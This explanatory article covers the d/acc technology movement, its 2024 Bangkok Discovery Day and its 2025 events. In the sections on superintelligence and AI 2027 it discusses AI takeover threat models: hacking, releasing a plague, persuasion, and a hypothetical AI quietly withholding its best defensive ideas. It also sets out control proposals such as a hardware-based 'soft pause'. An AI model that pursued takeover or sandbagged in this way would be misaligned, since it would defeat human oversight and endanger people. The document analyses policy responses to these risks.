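# The d/acc community, 2024–2025: the Devcon Discovery Day, later gatherings, residencies and grants

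## What d/acc is and who gathered around it

d/acc is a proposal about which technologies to speed up. Its supporters want money and talent to go first into tools that protect people, and among those they prefer tools that individuals and small communities can run for themselves. The "acc" is short for acceleration. The "d" stands for several words at once: defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential, the last meaning that some technologies should advance faster than others.

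Vitalik Buterin, who named d/acc in November 2023, co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a record that many independent computers maintain together so that no single owner controls it. Ethereum can run programs as well as record payments, and Roberts (2026) describes its long-standing promise as a global computer that anyone can use. Fortune (2023) called it the world's second most valuable blockchain. Many of d/acc's early followers were people who build on Ethereum. Some of them met for a day in Bangkok in November 2024, and more gatherings, residencies and small grants followed over the next year.

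### The argument of 2023

Buterin (2023) wrote *My techno-optimism* in response to the "techno-optimist manifesto" that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published the month before. He shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm. Life expectancy rose so much over the last century that even the world wars appear only as dips in the curve, and Buterin therefore considered a decade of delay very harmful. But he disputed the idea that the pursuit of profit alone will find the right kind of progress. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became good because decades of worry about the climate pushed engineers to work on them, and companies and states to pay for the research.

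Buterin worried about AI for two reasons. A superintelligent system, one far more capable than humans, might escape human control and in the worst case kill everybody. An obedient one could also be terrible, because a dictator with robot soldiers and automated surveillance would no longer need the people who can refuse orders today. Buterin thought many plans for dealing with the first danger made the second worse, because they gave a small group extreme and opaque power with little more than hope that it would be used well. He wanted a plan that didn't require trusting anyone that much.

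The main idea in d/acc is defence. Some technologies make it easier to attack people and others make it easier to hold attackers off, and Buterin thinks the balance between the two shapes politics as well as safety. For example, Switzerland can leave so much power with its cantons partly because mountains protect it, while the open Eurasian steppe produced governments that concentrated power.

Defence also helps democracy by reducing the need to agree on whom to punish. A community that can't block a harm with tools has to make that decision, and groups without a central authority are bad at it. Buterin once proposed letting people in a donation scheme he advised pay to take money away from projects they thought harmful, and many of them hated the idea. Faster vaccines leave less reason to go after people who spread a disease, and better tools for spotting scams and falsehoods give people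 less reason to fight over censorship. This argument doesn't depend on the example of Switzerland, which was hand-picked and proves little about whether easy defence produces democracy.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin sorts defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, then divides each in two. He divides atoms by scale, into large physical things and biology. He divides bits by how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defence covers cases where they easily agree, such as theft from an online wallet, and info defence covers cases where they don't, such as a claim that half its readers believe and the other half call a lie.

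For physical defence, he mentions missile shields but thinks resilient infrastructure is more underrated, since most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than the blasts. One of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected during the war with Russia.

In biology, a simple example is clean indoor air. Filters, ventilation and far-UVC lamps, which disinfect air with a band of ultraviolet light, cut the spread of airborne germs, including ones nobody has identified yet, without requiring people in the room to do anything. Buterin compares this to how nineteenth-century engineers beat cholera by cleaning the water. He also funds such work through Balvi, which grew out of a 2021 windfall of Shiba Inu coins (a cryptocurrency). Balvi pays for work on air quality, vaccines and testing, on condition that the results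 are open source.

His favourite tool in cyber defence is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets people prove a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, someone whose passport carries a government's digital signature can use it to prove to a website that they are a citizen of that country and have only one account there, without revealing their name. The website can then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without holding a list of identities that someone might steal. Such schemes are called proof of personhood.

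Community Notes is the standard example of info defence. Users of X write short corrections to misleading posts, and the algorithm picks the notes that people across the political spectrum approve of, so a faction can't get a note shown by numbers alone. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as estimates of probability, also count as info defence. Buterin admits to some "shoehorning" in this part of the scheme, since software that helps a well-meaning group find consensus isn't really defending anyone.

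### e/acc, a pause and differential technology development

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers fast when Buterin wrote. Its adherents hold that technology, including AI, should advance as quickly as possible. Buterin shares their opposition to slow drug approval, and he calls d/acc a more selective subspecies of e/acc. He disagrees with them about AI and weapons. He argues that enthusiastically supporting American military technology makes sense only for someone who expects the dominant power to be in the right in most conflicts, now and in the future.

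Buterin was still having this argument in 2026, when he debated Guillaume Verdon, who speaks for e/acc under the pen name Beff Jezos (recorded in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*). According to Coinlive, Buterin said he did not oppose artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work, but thought it would be safer to reach it in eight years than in four.

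Buterin shares the fears of people who want to pause AI but dislikes their usual remedy. He thinks "You should just stop" gives developers nothing to do, and he sees the single international body in many proposals for control as the beginnings of a small world government. He polled people online on whether they would rather let one body monopolize advanced AI with a ten-year head start or delay it by ten years for everybody. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. The polls were small, and the people who answer them aren't a representative sample of the public. Taken at face value, the results also support a pause more than they support d/acc, and Buterin wondered whether an outright ban on the most advanced research might be more popular than licensing.

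He also did not trust the opposite approach, in which many competing AIs would keep one another in check. Ethereum's developers had to work deliberately to reduce one dominant program's share of their network from above 70% to under 45%, and a leading superintelligent AI might get too far ahead before anyone could react. In 2023 he instead suggested that humans gradually merge with AI, starting with AI as a tool under constant human direction, then moving to brain-computer interfaces, and eventually perhaps to uploaded minds.

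human.tech's *What is d/acc* traces the core of d/acc to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's differential technological development, the idea of changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come before dangerous ones. Buterin also described d/acc to effective altruists, whose literature already included the idea, as a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values.

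In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) describes what can go wrong when people drop defence, decentralization or acceleration. People who keep defence but drop decentralization could end up in something like a world where everybody wears a tag that uploads video and sound for machines to interpret. That world might be very well defended, but Buterin objects that the centre is often the source of the risk. People who drop defence face a constant danger of catastrophe, or of a "protector" who never leaves. People who drop acceleration will, outside a totalitarian world, lose ground to whoever cheats.

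Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, credited the first essay with pleasing both accelerationists and people who worry about AI. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, admired how it joined ideas that usually conflict, but asked what would have to change in markets for defensive work to pay.

### The objection about superintelligence

In January 2025 Buterin listed the past year's progress: verifiable open-source vaccines, wider recognition that indoor air matters, a breakout year for prediction markets, zero-knowledge proofs in government ID, open-source medical imaging, and the Discovery Day in Bangkok. He advocates d/acc, and his list includes no measurements and does not show that d/acc caused any of this progress. He also concedes that the leading projects in most of these fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary.

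Buterin found the criticism from people who work on AI safety most compelling. They told him that building good defences would be a fine plan with fifty years to prepare, but that AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, so regulation was also needed to slow down dangerous work. He acknowledged that his first essay had offered nothing specific on this.

He was wary of the obvious kind of AI regulation. California's SB-1047, the main AI bill of 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a model near the state of the art for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their own militaries, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster. So his first choice was legal liability, which would let people sue whoever causes harm with AI. He would start with users, because they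 decide what a system does and, if liable, would demand systems that stay under their control. Since many users could never pay for a catastrophe, he would also hold liable the companies that offer or develop the model. His most distinctive suggestion is to make the owners of hijacked equipment liable as well. If an AI broke into a laboratory's computers and did something terrible with them, the laboratory would have to pay, which gives laboratories a reason to secure their machines beforehand.

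If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to impose a "soft pause", cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In the more advanced version, manufacturers put a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer machines. The hardware runs only if it receives signatures each week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. Any one of the three can halt the machines by withholding its signature. The signatures aren't tied to particular devices, so those that keep one data centre running keep all of them running, and no government can quietly exempt its army.

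A global off switch is somewhat at odds with Buterin's support for decentralization, though he would split control of it among three holders. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. They are meant to buy time to build defences. An AI that wanted to take over might hack computers, release a plague or persuade people to submit, and d/acc has a branch for defending against each of these.

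Coinlive reported that one user soon called the soft pause naive without military enforcement, which the user said would never come. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting, but thought it easier than other ways of pausing. He argued that once the locks are in the hardware, a country that wants to defect has to manufacture new chips, which takes months, whereas it could break a ban that exists only on paper almost immediately. This answers the worry about later cheating, but does less to show how rival powers could be brought to install the locks at all.

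In July 2025 d/acc faced a harder test over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its makers intended) wipes out humanity with bioweapons in 2030. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everybody else's defences do not improve. For an airborne disease, he guessed that, with near-universal adoption, better air quality would cut transmission by a factor of four, instant detection and quarantine by three, and a modest boost to the immune system by one and a half. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, so a virus that each carrier would have passed to fifteen people would reach fewer than one, and the outbreak would die out. He argued that a real chance of failure might deter the attack, not that humans would win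 such a war cleanly. He still favoured slowing AI down, preferably through a treaty on advanced hardware.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with a surprising amount of this, including the danger of building a single AI hegemon, but questioned who would supply the defences. Buterin wants people to have AI that is loyal to them, but in the AI 2027 scenario nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski similarly argued that if all the best AIs belong to one hostile coalition, they can withhold the defensive technology or produce bad versions of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI and said he hadn't yet read the piece, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. Tom Davidson was more hopeful. He thought defenders could survive being six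 months behind because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, even for an AI trying to take over, and that human experts might catch a system that was holding back its best defensive ideas.

The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Buterin wrote that defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor gets very far ahead, and Kokotajlo accepted that a friendly rival could foil any particular attack if it kept close enough. So much depends on how large the leader's lead is, and on whether anyone near the front has an AI that deserves trust. d/acc tools do little to settle the second question. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands*, from December 2026, Buterin now argues against "Plan C", under which safety-minded laboratories would pull ahead of less trusted rivals and then press for a worldwide halt.

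### Devcon and Zuzalu

Most of the people who took up d/acc already had places to meet. The Ethereum Foundation runs Devcon, a large conference for developers and researchers, and Devconnect, a week of separate events in one city. Zuzalu was a pop-up city in Montenegro in 2023 whose residents lived and worked together for weeks. AI was already a topic there, and Buterin later published a chart from Zuzalu showing how widely people's forecasts for advanced AI differed.

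At Zuzalu, residents also built and tested Zupass, an app that stores tickets and memberships and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show facts about them. A resident could prove membership and vote in a poll without giving a name. Buterin reports that hundreds of people used it at Zuzalu, and thousands then used it for tickets at Devconnect. Zuzalu had several offshoots, including Edge City, which gathered in Chiang Mai, Thailand. Many participants in the later d/acc events came from Zuzalu and its offshoots.

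Buterin thinks the overlap is natural. Crypto communities share the taste for decentralization, and their members spend weeks at a time in the same rooms, which suits technologies that only work when a group adopts them, such as air filtering or collective fact-checking. But a tool can succeed among a few hundred people who like trying new tools and then fail everywhere else.

### Clifford's def/acc

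A second version of the idea began in London. In May 2024, *Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) announced a programme for founders of defensive technology companies at Entrepreneurs First, an investor that backs people before they have a company. Matt Clifford had advised the British government on its AI Safety Institute and helped lead the negotiations for the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. He recommended the essays by Buterin and Nielsen, and wrote that governments can blunt the spear by banning or regulating a dangerous technology, or people can strengthen the shield by building better protection. He called strengthening the shield "close to a free lunch", whatever one thinks of regulation.

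The overlap with d/acc is large. Both lists include pandemic detection, vaccines, cyber defence and tools for a shared sense of reality, and Clifford floats the idea of "Community notes for everything". He also asks which technologies could preserve human agency in a world of powerful AI, a question close to Buterin's own concerns.

Clifford's definition doesn't include a test for who controls the defensive technology. He asks what tools governments will need against terrorists with strong cyber weapons, and he takes missile defence as a model case, while Buterin is uneasy about military technology and wants protection that doesn't depend on central authorities. Clifford also wants the work to produce great companies. Buterin's Balvi requires open source, and he accepts that avoiding central points of control undermines many ordinary business models, so some of the projects he cares about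 would need continuing public or charitable support.

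## The Discovery Day in Bangkok, November 2024

Devcon ran from 12 to 15 November 2024 at a convention centre in Bangkok and drew 12,500 people, according to *DEVCON7*, a page from the regional Ethereum community. On the third day, supporters of d/acc had one room, Breakout 3, from 10 a.m. until almost 7 p.m. Anyone with a conference ticket could come in, but they could also choose from more than a dozen other rooms, so the conference's total attendance doesn't show how many people came to Breakout 3.

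Devcon's announcement, *d/acc Discovery Day*, credits the session to Buterin, Vincent Weisser and two people named only as "Juan" and "Tim". Weisser had started Prime Intellect, a company working on open-source, decentralized AI. Juan is almost certainly Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, who was among the first confirmed speakers.

Devcon published the individual talks only six days before the session, and the day before it added two more and moved almost every afternoon talk, as Devcon's *Schedule changes* (2024) shows. The final list omits Shayne of the prediction market Polymarket, whom the organisers had announced as a speaker.

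The organisers hoped to inspire "actionable outcomes and potential projects". In an essay reposted by ChainCatcher, Buterin later called the day the first significant d/acc event. Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that people in these fields were "increasingly aware of each other's work". This is one organiser's impression, and it doesn't show that any projects resulted.

### The programme by subject

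Devcon scheduled 36 items, which add up to 445 minutes without the breaks. Sorted by subject, they come out like this:

| Subject | Items | Minutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Biodefence and health | 9 | 125 |
| Identity and money | 5 | 60 |
| Opening, political economy and closing panel | 3 | 60 |
| Secure hardware, cryptography and scam reporting | 4 | 55 |
| Neurotechnology and longevity | 6 | 50 |
| Public epistemics | 4 | 45 |
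| Swiss social technology, Ukraine and global catastrophes | 3 | 30 |
| Decentralized AI | 2 | 20 |

AI got surprisingly little time, given how much of Buterin's case for d/acc rests on the danger from it. A few talks could go in more than one row, but even with Patrick Mineault's eight minutes on neuroscience for AI safety and another five on AI agents in prediction markets, AI got only 33 minutes. This makes some sense because d/acc's other defences are also meant to work against a hostile AI, but it left little time to discuss whether anybody can build a trustworthy AI.

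Physical defence also got little time, although Buterin thinks resilient infrastructure is underrated. Rev Miller spoke for ten minutes on crypto in wartime Ukraine, then David Denkenberger and a co-speaker had ten minutes on surviving global catastrophes.

The day may have included less than twenty minutes on decentralized AI. Emad Mostaque of Schelling AI had a ten-minute slot at 17:40, and Devcon never announced that it was cancelled. But the recording of *Open + Decentralized AI* (Mostaque, 2024) lasts 25 seconds, while most of the day's other recordings run about as long as their slots. Either he didn't give the talk or the recording failed.

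Devcon also cancelled a talk on the day itself, which left a gap at 16:30. Two people from GrapheneOS, a non-profit project that makes a more secure version of Android, were to speak about hardening phones. They had also been due to introduce the system on another stage the day before. Devcon's *GrapheneOS* (2024) lists control over the USB port and a memory system that is harder to exploit among the topics for that introduction. Evan Miyazono's talk on the future of review, whose slot fits the d/acc schedule, had dropped out a day before the phone talk was cancelled.

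No d/acc talk focused on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. It is an obvious defensive technology, but Devcon had already given it a separate four-hour session on 12 November. The d/acc name also appeared outside the Discovery Day. In *d/acc-eth*, Tuzun (2024) asked what could destroy Ethereum and whether it needed a new body to reduce those risks.

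### Fake accounts and Community Notes

Much of the late morning was about how strangers can trust one another online without a central authority. The speakers on identity proposed different ways to prevent fake accounts. Remco Bloemen presented Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to check that each person signs up only once. Lasha presented zero-knowledge proofs based on passports. Martin Köppelmann's Circles uses social ties. Each member issues a personal currency, which has value only to people who have chosen to trust that member, so someone who creates fake accounts gets only currencies that nobody accepts.

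The iris scan requires trust in the scanning device, and the passport proof requires trust in governments, which can issue passports for people who don't exist. Circles requires neither, but it's difficult for newcomers who don't know any members.

Fake accounts also matter for Community Notes, because its users decide which corrections appear under posts on X. Jay Baxter, listed on Devcon's *Jay Baxter* page as its founding machine-learning lead, had a ten-minute slot to explain it. In *Community Notes*, Baxter (2024) describes the aim as a "credibly neutral" system.

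The team started with specific, sourced notes rather than general warnings. They showed prototypes to hundreds of people across the political spectrum, who consistently liked that the notes were specific and sourced, according to interview excerpts in *The making of community notes*, a thread on the forum Tildes. Baxter, interviewed alongside Coleman and colleagues in the original *The Making of Community Notes*, mentions that he had worked on recommender systems before. Community Notes uses similar mathematics. A film service predicts what someone will like from the tastes of similar people, and Community Notes uses the same kind of prediction to identify approval that comes only from similar people.

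Raters mark a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core model then predicts each rating r as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

μ is a baseline for all ratings, and i_u is how generous the rater is in general. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's slant is f_n, so their product is large when the two match and negative when they clash. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval the note earns regardless of viewpoint. A note normally needs an i_n of about 0.4 to appear.

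The software starts from the table of who rated what, with no labels marking users as left or right, and adjusts all these numbers together until its predictions are as close as possible to the real ratings. It also penalizes large values, and penalizes i_n more heavily than the viewpoint terms, so it credits a note with general appeal only when shared viewpoint can't explain the ratings.

For example, suppose two camps have viewpoints of −1 and +1, all raters have average generosity (i_u = 0), and the baseline is 0.4. All 900 raters from the first camp find a note helpful, and none of the 100 from the second do. The model fits the first camp's ratings if 0.4 + i_n − f_n = 1 and the second camp's if 0.4 + i_n + f_n = 0. The solution is f_n = −0.5 and i_n = 0.1, so the note fails despite 90% approval, and ten thousand more supporters from the first camp would not change either equation.

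Now suppose a second note also gets 90% approval, but gets it in both camps. Then f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5, and the note appears. (The penalty on large values would shift these figures a little.)

The method measures agreement across camps rather than truth, so an accurate note stays hidden if one camp rejects it. This is most likely on the most disputed subjects. Waiting for both sides to agree also takes time, during which the post keeps spreading. A group could also build up a false viewpoint by rating like its opponents for months, which is easier with many fake accounts.

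The idea has spread since Bangkok. Meta has used it to replace outside fact-checkers in the United States, but still removes posts that break its rules. A EuroPython talk abstract (2025) overstated the change by describing Meta as adopting the algorithm on all its platforms and winding down all other moderation. In 2025, X began letting AI programs write notes, which people still rate.

In December of that year, the research group Forethought proposed "community notes for everything", a phrase Clifford had used. Under the proposal in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), misleading content anywhere on the internet would come with context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. A large proportion alone wouldn't be enough, since the first note in the example had 90%.

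### Vaccines that outsiders can check

Buterin opened the afternoon with a talk on biosafety, and the eight talks after it were also about health. They included Louis Goessling on clean air, Tom Cirrito on open-source testing and Mary Lou Jepsen on cheaper medical devices. Soham Sankaran's talk tied the subject most closely to the audience's open-source habits. According to Devcon's *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives* (2024), he founded PopVax, an Indian company that uses computers to design proteins for mRNA vaccines.

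In the abstract of *Verifiable Open Source Vaccines to Save Millions of Lives*, Sankaran (2024) writes that hepatitis C, Strep A and tuberculosis together kill millions of people a year. He blames large drug companies for not investing in vaccines against these diseases, and adds that hesitant patients might refuse such vaccines even if they existed. PopVax aims to address this by developing the vaccines in India at much lower cost and with "radically greater transparency".

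The first complaint is only partly fair. GSK developed the most advanced new tuberculosis vaccine, though charities are paying for its final trial. A hepatitis C vaccine is also scientifically hard to develop because the virus mutates quickly, and an earlier candidate failed to prevent chronic infection.

Sankaran doesn't define "verifiable" in the abstract, but the way an mRNA vaccine works suggests what outsiders could check. Designers choose a protein for the immune system to recognise and write the genetic instructions for making it. A factory copies those instructions from a DNA template into mRNA, breaks down the template, and wraps the mRNA in tiny droplets of fat that carry it into cells. The cells make the protein for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it.

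If the company publishes the sequence, other scientists can confirm which protein it codes for. An independent laboratory can take a vial from a pharmacy, compare its mRNA with the published sequence, and measure leftovers from manufacturing. These checks don't require the company to give up its patents, so a vaccine can be verifiable without being open source, though PopVax's title refers to both.

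Checking a vial can't show that the vaccine prevents disease or is safe. That takes trials, and Sankaran reports no trial results in the abstract. Verification also might not persuade hesitant people, who may not trust the laboratory doing the checking either. It would probably be more useful to undecided people who want to hear from somebody other than the manufacturer.

### Laboratory outbreaks and vaccine contents

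Phillip Buckhaults spoke just before Sankaran. His talk, *What's In Your Dose?* (Buckhaults 2024), argues that tests and vaccines work better in a pandemic when the public trusts them, and that ways to verify them would increase trust and cooperation. There is little to object to in this argument, but his earlier work is disputed.

Buckhaults, a cancer researcher at the University of South Carolina, told state senators in 2023 that he had found DNA fragments in vials of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. These fragments are left over from the template. He worried that some could enter a cell's own DNA and wanted scientists to test vaccinated people for this. Regulators agree that small amounts of DNA remain, and many of them allow up to 10 billionths of a gram per dose. The FDA, the American regulator, replied that it had found no safety problem linked to the fragments and thought it quite implausible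 that they would reach a cell's nucleus. Australia's regulator ran its own tests on batches and found them within the limit. It also criticised reports of excess DNA for relying on unsuitable methods, some of which can mistake mRNA for DNA.

An outsider checked a product and raised a concern, and public laboratories then checked it again, which is close to how verification should work. But the exchange also alarmed people who never heard about the laboratories' checks, so open testing needs a trusted way to decide what the results mean.

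Alina Chan, a biologist at the Broad Institute, was one of two earlier speakers who dealt with a different failure of trust. She is known for arguing that COVID-19 probably began with a laboratory accident in Wuhan. The title of her talk, *The challenges of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists* (Chan, 2024), points to a conflict of interest, because the people best qualified to investigate an accident often work in the same field as those who may have caused it.

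MacIntyre (2024) argues more broadly in *Dark winter* that denial, silence and cover-up recur around unnatural epidemics, and that genetic engineering is raising the risk. She proposes using open sources for early warning. Software can search news reports and social media for clusters of unusual illness and detect outbreaks that officials would rather not announce.

Many virologists think COVID-19 came from animals. They point to early cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and to genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible animals in the same stalls. In June 2025 an advisory group of the World Health Organization found that the weight of the available evidence favoured an animal origin, but the group couldn't rule out a laboratory leak because China hadn't shared the records it needed. Early warning and clean air would be useful whatever the origin. The origin matters more for decisions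 about which experiments to allow and who should supervise them.

### Brains and decentralized AI

Six talks covered neurotechnology and longevity. Their connection to defence is clearer in light of Buterin's hope that people will keep up with AI by gradually merging with it. Benet introduced the field, and other speakers discussed brain interfaces and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain on a computer).

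Mineault's talk shared its title with a long survey from the same month, *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024). The survey looks for ways to copy into machines people's ability to cope with unfamiliar situations, understand what others mean and cooperate. It assesses eight proposals and applies differential technology development within a single field by preferring those that improve safety without making AI much more capable.

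One proposal is to learn from the brain's sensory systems how to make AI harder to fool. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make an AI misidentify it. Researchers would record how a brain responds to many images and train a model, a "digital twin", to predict those responses. If such changes didn't fool the twin either, the researchers would study why and build the same mechanism into ordinary AI systems. Other proposals include training AI directly on brain data, inferring what goals the brain is built to pursue, and using neuroscience methods to study what happens inside AI models.

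The obvious objection is that humans aren't safe. They wage wars, favour their own groups, and can be both very intelligent and very cruel. Mineault and colleagues accept this and propose copying only selected traits, such as robust perception. That helps, but it assumes researchers can separate the good traits from the rest. They also acknowledge in their survey that many of the proposals are at a very early stage and that some could increase the risk. Detailed simulation of a whole brain, the subject of the emulation talk, is probably many years away. That may be too late if superintelligence arrives in about six years, as Buterin's critics feared it might.

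Weisser's talk on decentralized AI came at the other end of the day, and Devcon's *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai* gives his aim as solving "decentralized + open source ai". The attraction is that no single company or government would control the most capable systems, but that also makes a dangerous system hard to withdraw. Decentralization is also hard to reconcile with the soft pause that Buterin proposed two months later, because locks in industrial hardware would stop much less if people learned to train leading models on scattered consumer machines.

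### The economists and the closing panel

Buterin chose to end the day with two economists, Eli Dourado and Robin Hanson, who had both spoken earlier. Dourado, chief economist of the Abundance Institute (Devcon, 2024), had the day's longest solo slot, twenty minutes immediately after Buterin's opening, and used it to ask who will pay for defence. Much of defence is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contribute, so everybody has a reason to let others pay. In *The political economy of d/acc*, Dourado (2024) points out that people have often supplied public goods privately, and suggests using the same tools to reduce AI risks without central control.

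Economists often use the lighthouse as an example of a public good. Private owners ran many English lighthouses and collected fees from ships in port, but they could do this only because the Crown had given them the right to charge. A fund for air filters or open vaccines has no similar place to collect fees, so it has to rely on gifts, prizes, or agreements in which people pledge money on condition that enough others do too.

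Hanson addressed how to decide what is worth doing. In *Public epistemics and futarchy*, Hanson (2024) says he has worked on betting markets for 35 years and notes that crypto projects had begun to try out his ideas in the past year, especially for governance. Futarchy is his proposal to vote on goals and let markets choose the means. Suppose a town wants fewer sick days in its schools and is considering air filters. It opens two markets on next year's sick days per pupil. Bets in one stand only if the town buys the filters, bets in the other only if it doesn't, and everyone in the cancelled market gets their money back. If the prices settle at six days with filters and eight without, the town buys the filters.

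People using this method can mistake a warning sign for a cause. If traders expect the town to buy filters only when officials foresee a bad flu season, the price with filters may be higher even though filters help. Basing the decision on prices alone reduces this problem but gives a rich opponent more reason to distort them. Small markets also attract few informed traders. Hanson then discussed such markets with four others, including Köppelmann and the investor Joey Krug, in a fifteen-minute *Prediction market panel* (Hanson, Martin K and colleagues, 2024).

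The closing session was a half-hour panel with Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky since 2008 that one AI is unlikely to suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. If he is right, defenders have time to keep up, and d/acc's prospects look much better. Of the three, only Buterin had also spoken about biology, the day's largest subject. The schedule listed eighty minutes of mingling afterwards.

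## The d/acc days of 2025: Berkeley, Taipei, Singapore and Buenos Aires

Buterin and his supporters held four more d/acc days in 2025, three of them alongside larger Ethereum gatherings. They kept the format of short talks from morning until late afternoon, but the emphasis moved from biology towards computer chips.

### Berkeley

The year's first d/acc day took place on 13 March at the University of California, Berkeley, during ETHSF, a week of events around San Francisco Bay. Berkeley RDI, a university centre that works on decentralized AI and blockchains, co-hosted it. ETHSF's *&lt;d/acc day&gt; @ UC Berkeley* (2025) gives the aim as "expanding the movement and forging alliances" but leaves the agenda blank. cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) includes the agenda, with 31 items and several misspelled names.

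AI got much more time than it had in Bangkok. Six items with AI in the title took about 80 minutes in total, compared with 33 minutes at the Discovery Day. Buterin and Dawn Song, who helps run Berkeley RDI, had a half-hour panel on building responsible, decentralized AI. Weisser repeated his decentralized AI talk, and others spoke on personal AI networks and on robots that people can govern. The extra time was probably due largely to the co-host, since the later days had no AI research centre behind them and gave AI less time.

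Tim Ansell's talk, "So you wanna tape out a chip?", was also the first to present chips as something the audience might make. Taping out means sending a finished design to the factory. Ansell had led Google's work on free design kits, which describe what a particular factory can build. Factories usually keep their kits secret, so designers who use them can't publish the complete layout of their chips.

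### Taipei

The next d/acc day was part of ETHTaipei, whose main conference ran on 1 and 2 April (York, 2025, *Note*). The d/acc Day listing has no date but places the event in Zhongshan district. A press release on BlockTempo (2025) puts the conference across the city in Nangang, so the d/acc day was probably a separate event in the same week. People needed the host's approval to attend.

Most of the nineteen talks have no published title, so they can't be counted by subject, but many of the speakers came from Taiwan's civic technology scene, where programmers build tools for public debate and government. Audrey Tang and Gisele Chou spoke together straight after Buterin. Devcon's *Audrey Tang* describes Tang as Taiwan's first digital minister and credits Tang with helping to shape the country's COVID-19 response and protect its 2024 elections from cyber interference. Other speakers came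 from the news project READr Mesh and from HackMD, a shared document editor.

Taiwan's main contribution to d/acc is experience of using such tools in real politics. The best-known one is Polis, which its co-founder Colin Megill had presented at Berkeley. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. They can't reply to one another, which removes most of the reward for provoking people. The software groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. Taiwanese volunteers and officials used it in 2015 to discuss how to regulate Uber. They found agreement, previously hidden by the quarrel between taxi drivers and Uber's supporters, on points such as insurance.

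Polis identifies agreement across camps much as Community Notes does, but people use it before a decision rather than to judge a post. One weakness is that officials can ignore the result. Another is that participants choose themselves, so a statement with support in every group may still be unpopular with everyone who didn't take part.

### Singapore

Singapore's d/acc day was on 30 September at the ArtScience Museum. The d/acc Day (2025) agenda lists 22 talks after a welcome from ml_sudo, a pseudonymous organiser who also hosted in Buenos Aires as "sudo". Three talks were about building or securing AI models. Gabriel Chua of GovTech, the government's technology agency, spoke on open-source AI safety. Brandon Ong presented SEA-LION, a family of open language models for Southeast Asia from the national programme AI Singapore, and Chen Guang of Nous Research covered the later stages of training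 open models.

A small country has its own reasons to dislike depending on a few American or Chinese companies, so government teams can fit in at an event about decentralization. Anybody can also download an open model and run it without the Singapore government's permission. Attackers can use open models too, which makes Chua's subject more pressing.

Many of the remaining speakers were local. Bing Wen spoke for CheckMateSG, whose volunteers check suspicious messages that people forward to them, and Saad Chinoy showed 3D-printed aids for disabled people. Two talks came from groups working on soil and urban food growing. This work is relevant to resilience because Singapore imports more than 90% of its food, but vegetable plots in such a dense city could replace very little of those imports.

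Buterin spoke twice. His second talk was about open silicon, chips whose designs anyone can inspect. Days earlier he had published an essay on the same theme. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik's new article*, he argued that openness and verifiability become necessities "when technology controls everything".

### Buenos Aires

The last d/acc day of the year was on 19 November at La Rural, an exhibition centre in Buenos Aires, and was open to anyone with a Devconnect ticket. Open hardware dominated the morning. The d/acc Day (2025) agenda lists nine items after the talks by Buterin, sudo and Julian Zawistowski of the funder Octant, and five of them have silicon, hardware or trusted execution environments (TEEs) in the title. The other four were close to the theme. For example, Afonso Tinoco explained oblivious RAM, which hides the order in which a program looks things up in memory, because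 that order can reveal the data even when the memory is encrypted. Late in the afternoon, Buterin moderated a half-hour session on the difficulties of building hardware in the open.

None of the 28 titles mentions AI. The subject wasn't entirely missing, because Nicola Greco's "Scaling Trust" shares its name with a programme to let AI agents deal securely with one another, run by the British research funding agency ARIA. But AI got 80 minutes in March and perhaps ten in November, in a year when Buterin's most serious critics were asking whether any defence could keep up with it.

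The afternoon was more varied, with talks on Long COVID, prediction markets, food losses and innovation policy in Bhutan. Mashbean, who had spoken in Taipei, presented lessons from Taiwan.

### How a chip certifies its code

A TEE is a sealed part of a chip that runs code its owner can't read and certifies which code ran. *A lightweight introduction to TEEs and how they're being used today* discusses an example from Ethereum. The builder of a block of transactions chooses their order and can profit by placing a trade ahead of someone else's. Flashbots, a company working on this problem, joined the block builder BeaverBuild in an effort to let users check that the builder follows a fixed rule.

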